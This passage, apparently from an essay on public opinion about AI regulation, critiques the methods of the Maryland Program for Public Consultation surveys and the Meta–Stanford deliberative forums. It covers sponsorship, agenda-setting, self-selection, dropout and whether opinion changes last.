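The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation uses a quicker method that involves no discussion. In the program's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, each person reads a short briefing on a proposal, rates arguments for and against it, and recommends what their elected representatives should do. Experts on each side of the debate review the material. The program surveyed 3,610 registered voters for its first study of AI, in March 2024, and 1,202 adults for another in the summer of 2025.

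Unlike the forums with Meta, these surveys cover government action, which people generally support. In 2024, the Program for Public Consultation found overwhelming support in both parties for new laws on deepfakes. Voters also wanted the United States to work towards an international agency to regulate large AI projects. In the program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats supported a treaty against weapons that choose their own targets.

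Another proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as in hiring or healthcare, to pass a government test before use. In 2025, between 59% and 69% of people found each argument against such rules convincing, including the argument that too much caution would harm innovation. The Program for Public Consultation concludes that Americans are wary of government regulation but "more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI".

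This is useful evidence that support for regulation doesn't depend on being unaware of the case against it. However, it can't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind, because people make their recommendation only once, at the end. If 75% support a proposal after reading both sides, the figure beforehand could have been 65% or 85%. The program could find out by asking a random half of its sample for a recommendation before they see any arguments.

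### Who pays and who sets the agenda

Meta had a commercial interest in the forums' results. It chose the four countries for 2023, all of which have many Meta users, and participants discussed products like its own. Meta hopes to sell personalized AI, and in *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* it interprets the results as broad public support for "a vision for personalized AI". The Stanford lab also works closely with the industry. It planned a symposium for July 2026, *Understanding AI Adoption*, whose topics included strategies for overcoming obstacles to adopting AI.

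The forums had some safeguards. An advisory committee vetted the 2023 briefings, and outside groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology vetted the 2025 ones. Meta has since agreed to support independent researchers who will evaluate the data, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*. Some results, especially the growing opposition to using people's conversations without telling them, were also inconvenient for Meta, which profits from personal data.

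The best evidence that sponsorship isn't the whole explanation comes from Norway, where the national research council, rather than a technology company, paid for a deliberative poll on AI in government. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024), participants considered using AI to decide where refugees settle, to help unemployed people into work and to inform parole decisions. They were more supportive overall once they knew more about these uses. The study had a control group, but it wasn't fully independent of the Stanford forums, since Fishkin and a colleague from the lab were co-authors.

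The choice of agenda probably matters more than any slant in the briefing. People who spend a weekend on how chatbots should treat their users will think much more about convenience and privacy than about unemployment or war. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) makes the related objection that deliberative polls ask people to choose among options someone else selected. A participant who thought nobody should build more powerful chatbots could not have expressed that view by rating the 2023 proposals.

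The agenda also limits what these polls can show about catastrophic risk. In 2023, participants responded to eight statements about the effects of chatbots, none of which concerned extinction or losing control of AI. The Maryland questions about autonomous weapons and large AI projects come closer, but they measure support for policies rather than fear. The Harvard audience estimated the risk of extinction before and after an event, but received no balanced briefing. The greater optimism in Stanford's forums therefore doesn't imply that deliberation would make people less afraid of catastrophe.

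The discussions themselves may also persuade people without informing them. In an earlier Stanford poll on political and climate reforms, Goyal and colleagues found that opinion moved further towards a proposal in groups whose members spoke up for it more. The link was stronger when speakers gave reasons and examples, but not when they introduced new information. If discussions of AI work the same way, changes in opinion may depend more on how well participants argue than on how many facts they learn.

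### Who turns up

YouGov interviewed 16,344 people for the 2023 forum, of whom 5,476 were interested. The organisers invited 3,974 of these, and 1,545 attended, fewer than one in ten of those interviewed. Chang and colleagues describe the participants as highly representative, and weighting did bring them close to the population in age, sex and education.

The forum's participants had more experience with AI than the general public. Before the forum, about 60% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, nearly twice the share that Pew found among all American adults the following year. People willing to spend a weekend discussing AI are evidently more interested in it than most. Comparing them with the control group can't correct for this, because the control group came from the same pool of interested people.

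This makes it hard to say what would happen if everyone deliberated. In the United States, a third of those interviewed were interested. If the forum had raised optimism by 4.6 points among people like them and left everyone else unmoved, optimism would rise nationally by only about 1.5 points. It could also rise by more than 4.6 points, because people with no interest in AI have more to learn, or fall, if many of them avoid the subject because they dislike it.

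Dropout also weakens the comparison with the control group. Goyal and colleagues say that the organisers assigned people to the two groups at random, but 74% of the control group completed the study and only 39% of those invited to deliberate did. Taking a second survey is much less work than giving up a weekend, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed in enthusiasm. In Germany, the two groups already differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the forum began. Subtracting the control group's change removes a constant difference, but it doesn't help if enthusiasts were already warming to AI faster than other people.

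The Maryland surveys take far less time but also rely on volunteers. The questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2025) gives a response rate of 7.9%, from online panels that people choose to join.

### Whether the changes last

Participants in the 2023 forum took the second survey after the event, while the discussions were fresh in their minds. Some of the effect of deliberation may fade as they forget the briefing or go back to friends who never read it. In the field experiment with human and algorithmic bosses, the effects of information lasted at least several days, but most policy debates go on for years.

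Surveying the participants and the control groups again would show whether the participants were still more hopeful about AI and still cared more about consent. This would be fairly easy, because the Stanford lab planned calls with participants from each of its forums with Meta since 2022 to tell them what the company had done with the results. The participants have since seen AI become far more capable than the chatbots they discussed, so even if the 2023 change in their views lasted, it might not predict what they would conclude from a new briefing today.
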